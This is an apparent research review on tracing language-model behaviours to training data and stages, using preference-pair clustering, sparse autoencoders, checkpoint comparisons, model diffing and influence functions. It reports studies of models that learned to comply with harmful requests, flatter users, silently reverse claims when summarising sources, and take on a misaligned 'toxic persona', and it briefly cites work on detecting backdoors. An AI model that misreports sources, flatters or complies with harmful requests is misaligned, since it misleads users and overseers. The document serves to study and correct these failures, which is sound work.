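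Even the result for bulleted lists shows only that the atom's direction controls how often the model uses them, not that the 143 training examples that activate the atom taught the model to use them. Gemma could write bulleted lists before this fine-tuning, and Rosser did not measure how often it did. Testing the examples' effect would require retraining the model without them and comparing it with a model retrained without 143 random examples, but Rosser did not retrain any models.

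### Matching changes in the model to preference data

Xiao and Aranguri found their clusters of preference pairs without specifying a behaviour either, but they used information about how the model had changed. They computed behaviour vectors for a random sample of real user prompts, again from OLMo 2's responses before and after preference training. They compared these with the datapoint vectors of randomly chosen preference pairs, this time using all the layers together. The result is a matrix S with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair:

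S_ij = cosine similarity between the behaviour vector of prompt i and the datapoint vector of pair j

A high value means that the model's response to the prompt changed in the direction the pair encourages. Xiao and Aranguri sorted the rows and columns with Ward's method, which starts with every row in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. Preference pairs end up close together if they match the same changes in behaviour, even if their texts have little in common.

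They sampled 350 prompts and 350 pairs, and kept only rows and columns with at least one similarity above 0.4. Four clusters stood out:

| What changed in the model's responses | What the preference pairs reward | Separate measurement, before and after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| More bold headings | Bold headings | 1.1 to 6.1 bold markers per response |
| Longer replies to greetings | Longer replies to short messages | 20 to 34 tokens per reply |
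| Compliance with some harmful requests | Compliance instead of refusal | Almost 0 to 7.63% harmful responses when the request includes a formatting instruction |
| The same compliance with harmful requests | Refusal instead of compliance (negative similarity) | – |

The last two clusters concern the same prompts, and someone who read only the data could not tell which kind of pair would have more influence. The rows of the matrix show that the model moved towards compliance on these prompts.

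The separate measurements show that the behaviours changed during preference training, but not which pairs were responsible. For example, many pairs outside the formatting cluster could have encouraged bold text. Each retraining test needed another full run of preference training, so Xiao and Aranguri tested only one of these behaviours in the runs described earlier. They chose compliance with harmful requests because it mattered for safety and had no obvious sign in the text.

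That choice depended on people reading the clusters and deciding which were worrying. An unexpected behaviour with no obvious label could go unnoticed even if the algorithm grouped it correctly. Small samples can also miss rare causes. The dataset has 378,341 pairs, so a pattern found in 3,000 of them would appear about three times in a sample of 350. A pattern found in only 300 would be missing from about three in four samples of that size.

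The approach did find a different problem in OLMo 3, a cluster of role-play prompts that drew harmful responses. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 50 new responses to each of these prompts from the checkpoints before and after preference training, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% to 70.0%. This resampling confirms that the behaviour changed on these prompts, but because the clustering selected them, the rates do not describe role-play in general. Xiao and Aranguri did not retrain OLMo 3 without the matching pairs.

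### Describing what preference data rewards

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe preference data without looking at any model trained on it. For each pair of responses, they computed the difference between the two text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the responses' meaning. They then trained a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A positive value of a feature can mean that the first response uses more emojis, and a negative value that the second does.

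A language model read five pairs that strongly activated each feature and wrote a short description of it. Another model then used the description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva's team kept the description only if the labels correlated with the feature. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. The team then used a logistic regression to measure how each feature relates to people's choices when the responses have the same length.

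This procedure separates how responses differ from which differences people prefer. For example, if the two responses in every pair share the same values, the dataset provides no direct evidence about a preference for secular over traditional values. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the pairs often differed in whether the model engaged with a controversial question. In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote several responses with deliberately diverse values, the pairs differed more in content. Developers can check how responses differ before they pay anyone to choose between them.

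The team applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the features that predicted preferences, including results from LMArena, a website where users vote between the responses of two models, and HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
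| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Several of these patterns could cause unwanted behaviour in a model. Rewarding optimism without criticism might encourage sycophancy, and penalising uncertainty might encourage overconfidence. Movva and colleagues note that earlier research found more overconfidence in models trained on HH-RLHF. They did not train models to test either effect.

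A feature's description can mislead, as the result for sustainability shows. After reading examples, Movva's team concluded that annotators rejected responses that brought up sustainability because it was irrelevant to what the user had asked. The description alone suggests that the annotators dislike environmentalism, but 75% of them identify as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on the data could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant because, as the team points out, a model can learn a feature that isn't the reason for people's choices.

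The descriptions also leave out some of what the data rewards. The features predicted preferences with an average score of 0.672 across five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fine-tuned reward model, which is trained on preference data to score responses, usually for reinforcement learning, averaged 0.766. The gap was small for LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large for HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), so the list could easily miss a worrying pattern in HH-RLHF. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs that work equally well can learn different features, so the list may also depend on the particular SAE.

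The embeddings come from a separate model, so these features describe only the data. Features from inside a language model are somewhat closer to the model's own processing. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from SAE features of Gemma-2 9B. On truthfulness data, the features that best separated better answers from worse ones included features for disagreement and untrue remarks. This shows that the model already represents a difference that preference training could use, but not that training uses it.

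Another option is to estimate influence before looking for patterns. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores the influence of responses that a model generated during reinforcement learning, then uses an SAE to describe how those with positive scores differ from those with negative scores. This connects the descriptions to an estimated effect on the model, but makes them depend on the accuracy of the influence scores.

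### Testing whether a model learned the pattern

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes to estimate the feedback implied by a fine-tuned model's activations, then compares these estimates with the real training feedback. Agreement would suggest that the model had learned the preferences in the data, but would not show which examples it learned them from.

Changing the data is a more direct test. Movva's team selected the LMArena pairs that most strongly activated the feature for refusals. In these pairs, users had usually preferred an unsafe response to a refusal. The team swapped which response was marked as preferred in up to 1,000 of them and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other tests stayed about the same.

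The original score of 8.9% means the reward model systematically favoured unsafe responses. Movva's team did not report switching random labels for comparison, but noisier labels would be expected only to move the score towards 25%, so they are unlikely to explain a score of 46.2%. The experiment therefore shows that the labels on these pairs strongly affect what the reward model favours. It does not show how much the original labels contributed, because switching a label removes the original training signal and adds the opposite one. It also does not show how a chat model would behave after training with this reward model.

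Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, ran a similar experiment with more controls. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs that focus on safety, then trained an SAE on each reward model's activations. For each feature, they added up its activation over the preferred responses (h⁺) and over the rejected responses (h⁻), and calculated

contrast = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

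The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the largest contrasts were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32. This filter makes the search less open-ended than the others because it requires choosing safety as the subject first.

They scored each pair by how much more its preferred response activated the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than its rejected response did. They then trained new reward models after either switching the labels of the highest-scoring pairs or removing the lowest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on tests of safety and general chat:

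| Change to the data | Safety, 1B (%) | Chat, 1B (%) | Safety, 3B (%) | Chat, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| Random 5% switched | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| Highest-scoring 5% switched | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |
| Random 4% removed | 92.97 | 91.06 | 94.32 | 92.74 |
| Lowest-scoring 4% removed | 94.20 | 90.77 | 96.46 | 90.86 |

Switching the selected pairs reduced safety by about 20 points without reducing chat accuracy, while switching random pairs barely affected safety. The features therefore clearly identified labels that matter specifically for safety. Removing suspect pairs, which is closer to what a developer would do, raised safety by only 1.9 and 1.6 points, even at the best of five removal rates. Removing random pairs from the smaller model's data gave safety scores between 91.22 and 92.97%, so that model's gain is probably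 real but not much larger than the variation between runs.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, kept the data fixed and examined which features preference training used. They froze Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and trained a small adapter on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The adapter could change the model only by raising or lowering SAE features at one layer. After training, they switched off the adapter's control over one type of feature at a time and measured the preference loss, which is lower when the model favours the preferred responses more strongly.

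Removing the features for style and formatting raised the smaller model's loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing those for subjects such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style features and to 2.67 without the subject features. The adapter had therefore met its training objective mostly by changing style. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not use the style features, scores on a test of truthfulness rose from 56.1 to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8% in the larger.

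Ordinary preference training may work differently, because it can change every layer and need not act through SAE features. The adapter also damaged the models badly. The larger model's GSM8K score fell from 75.7% to zero, while a fully fine-tuned version scored 77.8%. Ferrao's team relied on a language model to classify the features, and in some cases its labels agreed only moderately with human ones. Researchers could test whether UltraFeedback teaches an ordinary model to favour style by giving both responses in each pair the same formatting and repeating normal preference training.

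## Attributing behaviour to stages of training

Developers usually save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model, after each training stage. The simplest way to attribute a behaviour to stages is to measure it at every checkpoint and credit each stage with the change. If b_k is the rate of the behaviour after stage k, then

credit for stage k = b_k − b_(k−1)

The credits add up to the total change, and the calculation requires no gradients or retraining. It can also capture causes that no grouping of examples would reveal, such as a grader or a reward that affects a whole stage. But it identifies only the stage in which the behaviour changed, and the size of the change can depend on the earlier stages.

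### Why the order of stages matters

Suppose that a model's fine-tuning data and preference data each contain some examples that might encourage flattery. Its developers train it four times, with and without each set of suspect examples, and measure how often it flatters users:

| | Without the suspect preference data | With the suspect preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the suspect fine-tuning data | 2% | 6% |
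| With the suspect fine-tuning data | 5% | 20% |

If we add the suspect data in training order, fine-tuning gets credit for 3 percentage points (from 2 to 5%) and preference training for 15 (from 5 to 20%). If we add the preference data first, preference training gets 4 points and fine-tuning gets 14. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values for the two groups, which are 8.5 points for fine-tuning and 9.5 for preference training.

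Each of these divisions adds up to 18 points. They differ because 11 of the points appear only when both sets are present (20 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 11). Sequential differences give all 11 to the later stage, while the average splits them equally. The sequential figure for preference training is still useful, because removing the suspect preference data would lower the rate by 15 points. But the sequential figure for fine-tuning, 3 points, understates the effect of removing the fine-tuning data, which would lower the rate by 14.

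A series of published checkpoints usually covers three cells of such a table: neither stage, the first stage alone, and both stages. Filling the fourth cell, the later stage alone, takes another training run. The developers of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, published some runs of this kind. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version, including four in which reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model. Each of the four used a different kind of reward, so they do not exactly fill the fourth cell.

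*Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, also compares reinforcement learning with and without a preceding DPO stage. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model averaged 71.9 on ten benchmarks if it had started from the fine-tuned checkpoint and 74.1 if it had also gone through DPO. These scores do not show whether reinforcement learning added more after DPO or only preserved a gain that DPO had already made. The developers also tried continuing supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the DPO data. This lowered every benchmark score, whereas DPO on the full pairs improved the model. The effect of a stage therefore depends on its training objective as well as its data.

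### Summaries that misreport their sources

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, used stage differences to study a failure in summarisation. When a document makes a claim that a model has learned to reject, the model's summary sometimes softens or even reverses the claim without telling the reader. To measure this, the team wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template and present their content as the findings of a large study, but one makes a claim that models generally accept and the other makes a conflicting claim. An LLM judge decided whether each summary was faithful, and a summary could add a separate disclaimer and still count as faithful if it reported the claim. The faithfulness gap is the share of faithful summaries for the accepted claims minus the share for the conflicting ones.

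The team measured the gap at published checkpoints of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. They also ran the Tulu 3 pipeline themselves on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, once with all its data and once without the data about safety:

| Model | Gap after fine-tuning (points) | Gap after DPO (points) | Fine-tuning's share of the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 13% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 24% |
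| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 44% |
| Own run, all data | 9.7 | 21.8 | 44% |
| Own run, no safety data | 8.7 | 20.2 | 43% |

In the run without safety data, fine-tuning accounts for 8.7 points and DPO for the remaining 11.5. With all the data, the figures are 9.7 and 12.1. DPO contributes more in every row, but by widely varying margins. Zahraei's team used the Tulu 3 recipe, yet fine-tuning's share was 44% in their run and 24% in the published 8B model. They caution against comparing absolute gaps between the two, but the difference in shares suggests that repeating a recipe may produce a noticeably different split between stages.

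The figures for fine-tuning also include any gap already present in the pretrained model, because they measure the whole gap at the fine-tuning checkpoint. A related test on OLMo 3 did include the pretrained model. It used a fixed set of summaries to measure how often each checkpoint gave a faithful summary a better score than an unfaithful one. On safety topics, the pretrained model did this more often than the finished model, and the rate dipped sharply at DPO.

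To test whether safety data contributes to the gap, the team removed it from both fine-tuning and DPO. The final gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because faithfulness rose on safety topics (by 2.2 points after fine-tuning and 7.5 after DPO) but fell slightly on facts and mathematics. Safety data therefore explains part of the gap on safety topics but little of the gap overall. Because the team removed the data from both stages, the experiment cannot show whether safety data in one stage strengthens the effect of safety data in the other.

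In another run, Zahraei's team rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of the conflicting documents became the preferred responses, then repeated only DPO. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This shows that preference data can strongly affect the gap. Like Movva's switched labels, it does not show how much the original pairs contributed. The team had proposed that the original pairs marked faithful summaries of such documents as worse. But when they checked the reward model for Tulu 3, it scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4% on subjective ones. They accept that the reward does not simply favour unfaithful summaries, and that another training method might have had the same effect as DPO on the same data.

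Measuring a single rate can also miss a change in the type of failure. On safety topics, the share of summaries by Tulu 3 70B that silently reported the opposite of the source rose from 6.2% to 46.9% at the DPO stage. The share of hedged summaries, which a reader can more easily recognise, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. A developer who measured only hedging would have concluded that DPO made little difference.

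### Problems with comparing checkpoints

The training stage with the largest effect can differ between models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) studies how training narrows the range of a model's outputs by measuring the branching factor, which is roughly the number of next tokens the model effectively chooses between. On a story-writing task, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

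Each size has only one series of checkpoints, so the switch could be due to scale, recipe details or chance differences between runs. In a different open pipeline, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from that model, DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, each lowered it only slightly further, to about 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new responses from the model lowered it less than either. General claims such as "fine-tuning causes the loss of diversity" therefore need evidence from more than one pipeline.

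Checkpoints also differ in how people prompt them. A pretrained model continues a text, while a fine-tuned assistant expects a chat template, which is fixed formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested how much this matters for confident factual errors, which they defined as wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Across five pairs of pretrained and finished models, such errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the finished ones. In three pairs, the team also gave the finished model the same plain prompts as the pretrained one:

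| Model | Pretrained, plain prompt | Finished, chat template | Finished, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The entries are counts of confident errors on 22,267 questions. Huang's team conclude that changes in the parameters account for most of the increase, but their counts do not support this for every model. With plain prompts, about half of the increase remains for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama. Training clearly made confident errors more common even without the template. But if the prompt changes along with the checkpoint, the effect attributed to training will also include the effect of the prompt.

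A stage can also bring out something the model learned in an earlier stage. In one experiment in *LLM Probability Concentration*, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters wrote most of each response, but a small chat model supplied a word whenever the large model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the response, and a few were enough to bring the large model's branching factor down to the level of a fine-tuned model. The large model had apparently already learned the narrow range of continuations that follow an assistant-like opening during pretraining. Someone comparing checkpoints would attribute the whole reduction to later training.

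The same uncertainty applies to abilities. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B recalls information from its prompt. The model failed 194 of 400 tests after pretraining, 58 after fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of a probe that reads the information from the model's activations also rose most at fine-tuning, from 0.787 to 0.953. But the probe already worked fairly well on the pretrained model, and according to the paper, the comparison does not establish which stage formed the underlying representation.

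### How a habit spread from one reward

Verbal habits are useful for studying how behaviour changes across training stages because they are easy to count. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) traced the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which commercial chatbots use at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate of human writers. The construction became more frequent at supervised fine-tuning in five families of open models, and again at DPO in the two families that had a DPO checkpoint, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. In public preference data for these two families, preferred responses were also 14.7% and 26.5% more likely, respectively, to contain the construction than rejected ones.

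Peng's team describe this evidence as observational and say that establishing the cause requires retraining. Even after these increases, most of the open models used the construction less than people do. The stages of open pipelines therefore cannot by themselves explain why commercial models use it so much. The companies that train those models can examine their own data and rewards, but rarely publish the results.

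An exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

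The concentration of creature mentions in the Nerdy personality is a correlation. The personality used a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) that told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange. OpenAI acknowledges that this prompt could have produced some of the mentions without any special training. The people who chose the personality may also have talked about different subjects from other users.

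OpenAI then examined the rewards, using its coding agent Codex to help compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This is stronger evidence than the concentration in one personality, because comparing responses to the same task rules out differences in subject, and rewarding certain outputs directly trains a model to produce more of them.

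It still does not isolate the effect of the words themselves, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Peng's team addressed this problem for the construction they studied by editing only the relevant phrase and scoring the response again. In cases where the construction was unnecessary and the scores were not tied, three of five reward models scored the original order higher than a reversed version 68 to 77% of the time. A similar test for goblins would replace each creature with another metaphor. Reinforcement learning could increase goblin mentions whether the creatures or the general style raised the reward, but the test would show which of the two a correction should target.

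The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, so it did not immediately explain why creatures also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions of creatures during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to other conversations. This is the most natural explanation, but both increases could also share another cause, such as a second reward that favours playful language. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether both increases disappear.

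OpenAI also proposes that the habit spread through reused training data. Developers often use a model's responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded responses contain more goblins, the next round of fine-tuning teaches the model to mention them, which makes the habit more common in later responses. In support of this, OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

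In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This intervention changed how people used the model, not how OpenAI had trained it. If Nerdy users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins at the ordinary rate, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds without any change to the model. The drop therefore confirms that the Nerdy prompt mattered, but provides no evidence about the reward.

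GPT-5.5 is further evidence that the habit could persist without the prompt. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses out of the comparison. This fits the explanation that the habit had spread through the fine-tuning data. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may also have influenced it. Separating the two effects would require the same four runs as in the flattery example, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and keeping or removing the creature examples in the fine-tuning data.

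OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but its account includes no results from a model trained after those changes. The evidence that the Nerdy reward started the habit is good but circumstantial. How much the reward and the reused responses each contributed to the habit in GPT-5.5 remains unknown.

The case also shows that comparing the stages of a single model can miss where a behaviour began. Someone who measured how often goblins appeared only at GPT-5.5's own checkpoints might have found an increase at supervised fine-tuning and credited that stage, even though the fine-tuning examples could have come from an earlier model that reinforcement learning had already changed. Developers who train on model outputs need to trace that data back through earlier models as well as through the stages of the current one.

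### Comparing the features of checkpoints

Model diffing compares the activations of two checkpoints to find what changed inside the model. Unlike counting goblins, it doesn't require someone to notice the behaviour first. In a toy experiment, Kowal used it to find features that appeared only after fine-tuning on hostile text.

One approach is to pass the same texts through both checkpoints, apply a single SAE to the activations and look for features that have become more active. This works only if the SAE can describe both models. An SAE fitted to the earlier checkpoint may have no feature for something that a later stage created.

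A crosscoder learns one set of features for both checkpoints. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the standard equations. For a given token, let a₁ and a₂ be the activations of the earlier and later checkpoints. The crosscoder computes the feature activations f from both together, where W and b are learned parameters:

f = ReLU(W · [a₁; a₂] + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then uses f to reconstruct a₁ and a₂, with a separate decoder vector for each feature in each checkpoint. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, so that only a few features are active at once. If a feature's decoder vector is long for the later checkpoint and very short for the earlier one, the feature probably represents something new.

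This objective makes new features hard to find. A shared feature reduces both models' reconstruction errors for a single penalty, while a feature that exists in only one model reduces only that model's error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes this as a bias against features exclusive to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a related problem with narrow fine-tuning, which causes changes too subtle for existing crosscoders to recover.

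An alternative is to train an SAE on the difference a₂ − a₁. Anything that the two checkpoints represent identically cancels, so the features describe what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares this design with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter language model with 960-dimensional activations. Taking the difference discards information about what the earlier model was already representing, which can affect how much a given change matters.

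The best-known application is the 2025 work on persona features by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They used an SAE to compare models before and after fine-tuning on bad data that caused emergent misalignment. Several of the features that became more active corresponded to personas, and one, which they called a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations reduced them. These interventions are much stronger evidence that the feature influences behaviour than an increase in its activation alone.

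Model diffing does not identify the training data that created the feature. If an SAE finds a persona feature in the original model, this suggests that pretraining had already built it and that fine-tuning made the model use it more. Both stages may then be necessary, and dividing their joint effect raises the same problem as the 11 points in the flattery example. Model diffing shows which internal change accompanied a stage, but dividing responsibility between stages still depends on what would have happened without each one.

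A model's behaviour can also change without a clear change in measurements of its activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but a probe of its activations, which the researchers refitted at each checkpoint, showed no clear trend. The information may have remained available while the model became worse at using it, although the paper notes that the lack of a clear trend does not prove that the information stayed constant.

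### Influence that changes during training

Comparing checkpoints from the end of each stage doesn't show how the effect of an example can change within a stage. A picture of a dog may help an untrained model learn what animals look like, but later make it harder for the model to tell dogs from cats. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They use "stage" for a period in which a model learns a particular structure. Here those periods are called phases, to distinguish them from training stages such as DPO.

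The ordinary influence formula is awkward for this purpose because it assumes that training has reached a minimum. Lee's team used a Bayesian influence function, which replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance:

influence of z on f = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

The covariance is taken over many slightly different versions of the model. The team generated them by starting from a checkpoint and taking small gradient steps with random noise, while a penalty pulled the parameters back towards the checkpoint. At each step, they recorded the loss on the training example and the value of f. When f is the loss on a test example, a negative influence means that the training example helps. Versions with a lower loss on the training example also tend to have a lower loss on the test example, so giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss.

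This measure works at any checkpoint and needs no initial fitting, unlike EK-FAC. It takes more computation per query, so it is better suited to small sets of examples at many checkpoints than to searching a large corpus.

Lee's team used it to predict what happens when a model moves from one phase to the next. Suppose that a fraction p of the sampled versions are in the new phase and the rest are in the old one. The covariance is then

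average covariance within each phase + p(1 − p) · ΔL(z) · Δf

where ΔL(z) and Δf are the differences in average loss between the two phases. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the versions are evenly divided, but only 0.09 when 10% are in the new phase, and zero when all of them are in the same one. The second term therefore peaks in the middle of the transition. If the new phase is better for both examples, this term makes the influence more helpful. If it is better for one and worse for the other, the term makes the influence more harmful and can reverse its sign. The sign can also change because the covariance within the new phase differs from that in the old one.

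The team first tested these predictions on a network that learns the properties of eight living things. The network is known to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example at first helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals, but made this harder while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Its influence on the cat changed in the same way, but later.

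Retraining without the dog example gave curves of similar shape. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team displayed the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. But an exact analysis of the network, which did not depend on those settings, also gave similar curves, as did the classical influence function with damping. The evidence that influence changes over time is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Bayesian measure is the best way to detect those changes.

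In another experiment, they removed the dog example for only 100 epochs at a time. Removal had the most harmful effect on the cat around epoch 3,000 and the most helpful around epoch 6,000, which matched the two extremes of the estimated influence. Removing the same example can therefore have opposite effects at different points in training.

The first test on language models used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Lee's team grouped tokens by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and tokens that continue a repeated pattern, then averaged the influence between groups at each checkpoint. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them. The influence of tokens in repeated patterns on each other grew from about step 128 until about step 30,000, then declined. Other researchers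 had found a similar rise and fall in the circuit that includes induction heads.

To test whether timing matters causally, the team trained models with 3 million parameters from the same starting point on the same data in the same order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on tokens in repeated patterns by four during a different period of 500 steps. Without this change, induction heads formed around step 7,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented them from forming stably, while extra weight from step 2,000 to step 2,500 barely changed when they formed. In later periods, it made them form as early as step 5,000. The influence estimated in the unchanged model predicted this pattern, becoming more helpful in the periods when extra weight worked best.

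The experiment would be more convincing if the team had also given extra weight to other tokens, because multiplying part of the loss by four near the start of training might disrupt learning no matter which tokens it affects. The models are also tiny, and there was only one run for each period. The result is compatible with Chen's, in which induction heads formed even with most of the data masked.

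### Adding up influence over a whole run

Other methods combine the effects from different times into one score. They start from the update rule of gradient descent, in which each step moves the parameters against the gradient by a learning rate η. If an example z gets a little extra weight throughout training, let δ_t be the resulting shift in the parameters at step t, per unit of extra weight. Then

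δ_(t+1) = (I − ηH_t) · δ_t − η∇L(z, θ_t)

The first term is what remains of the earlier shift after one more training step on the rest of the data. The second is the new shift from z. Unrolling means applying this rule from the first step to the last. It is valid even if training did not reach a minimum, but doing it exactly would require the curvature H_t at every step.

Bae and colleagues introduced a more practical version called SOURCE in 2024. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps with average gradient g and average curvature H, the new shift is approximately

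−(I − e^(−ηKH)) · H⁻¹ · g

and the next segment, with its own values of K and H, multiplies this shift by e^(−ηKH). In a very long segment, the exponential approaches zero and the first expression becomes −H⁻¹g, the shift in the ordinary influence formula. In a short segment, the length of training limits the shift in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so the method needs no damping constant to keep it finite.

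If segments follow the boundaries between training stages, we can estimate how much of an earlier stage's effect survives a later one. In a steep direction where ηKH is 3 during preference training, about 5% of a shift from fine-tuning would remain, compared with about 90% in a flat direction where ηKH is 0.1. Preference training could therefore erase some of what fine-tuning taught and leave the rest mostly intact.

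Lee's team point out that adding up an example's effects across segments can hide changes in sign. Suppose an example lowers a test loss by 0.04 in one segment and raises it by 0.04 in another. The effects sum to zero, and removing the example from the whole run would indeed change nothing, at least to a first approximation. But removing it from only one segment would change the loss, so a developer who can edit one stage at a time needs the separate contributions.

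Those contributions still do not divide a joint effect between stages. In the flattery example, suppose the rate varies linearly with the weight of each set of suspect data when the other set's weight is fixed. With both sets at full weight, the derivatives are 14 points for fine-tuning and 15 for preference training. Each derivative correctly predicts the effect of removing that set alone from the complete pipeline, but their sum is 29 points, compared with a total increase of 18, because it counts the 11 shared points twice.

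## How the accuracy of these explanations is checked

Developers might attribute a model's sycophancy to 20,000 fine-tuning examples that pushed it along a flattery direction. This explanation is correct only if the direction captures the model's tendency to flatter, training on the examples moves the model along that direction, and changing the examples changes how often the model flatters users.

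Each claim needs its own test because each can fail on its own. The direction thought to represent flattery might instead track polite wording, in which case polite examples would strengthen it without making the model more likely to praise a bad business plan. Removing the examples thought to cause flattery might reduce it only because removing that many examples of any kind weakens the training.

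### Whether the concept captures the disposition

A held-out prediction test measures how well the strength of a concept predicts behaviour on prompts that weren't used to find that concept. Developers might find a flattery direction from replies about poems and code, then check whether it also picks out flattering replies about business plans. They should split the prompts by subject, because a random split puts the same subjects in both sets, and a direction that partly tracks poetry would still do well. They also need to compare the result with a baseline, such as always guessing the more common outcome, which Habibi's regression barely beat.

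A concept can predict behaviour without causing it, so researchers also run steering tests, in which they add the concept's direction to the model's activations or subtract it and check whether the behaviour changes. When Xiao and Aranguri added twice their behaviour vector to the earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint, harmful responses to requests with a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%, while responses to other harmful requests barely changed. A vector that weakened refusals in general would have affected responses to both kinds of request.

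The test was not fully independent, since Xiao and Aranguri had also used steering to choose the layer. They tried layers 16 to 26 and kept layer 20 because it and layer 19 worked best. Picking the best of 11 layers exaggerates the effect, though probably not by enough to explain a rise of 29 points.

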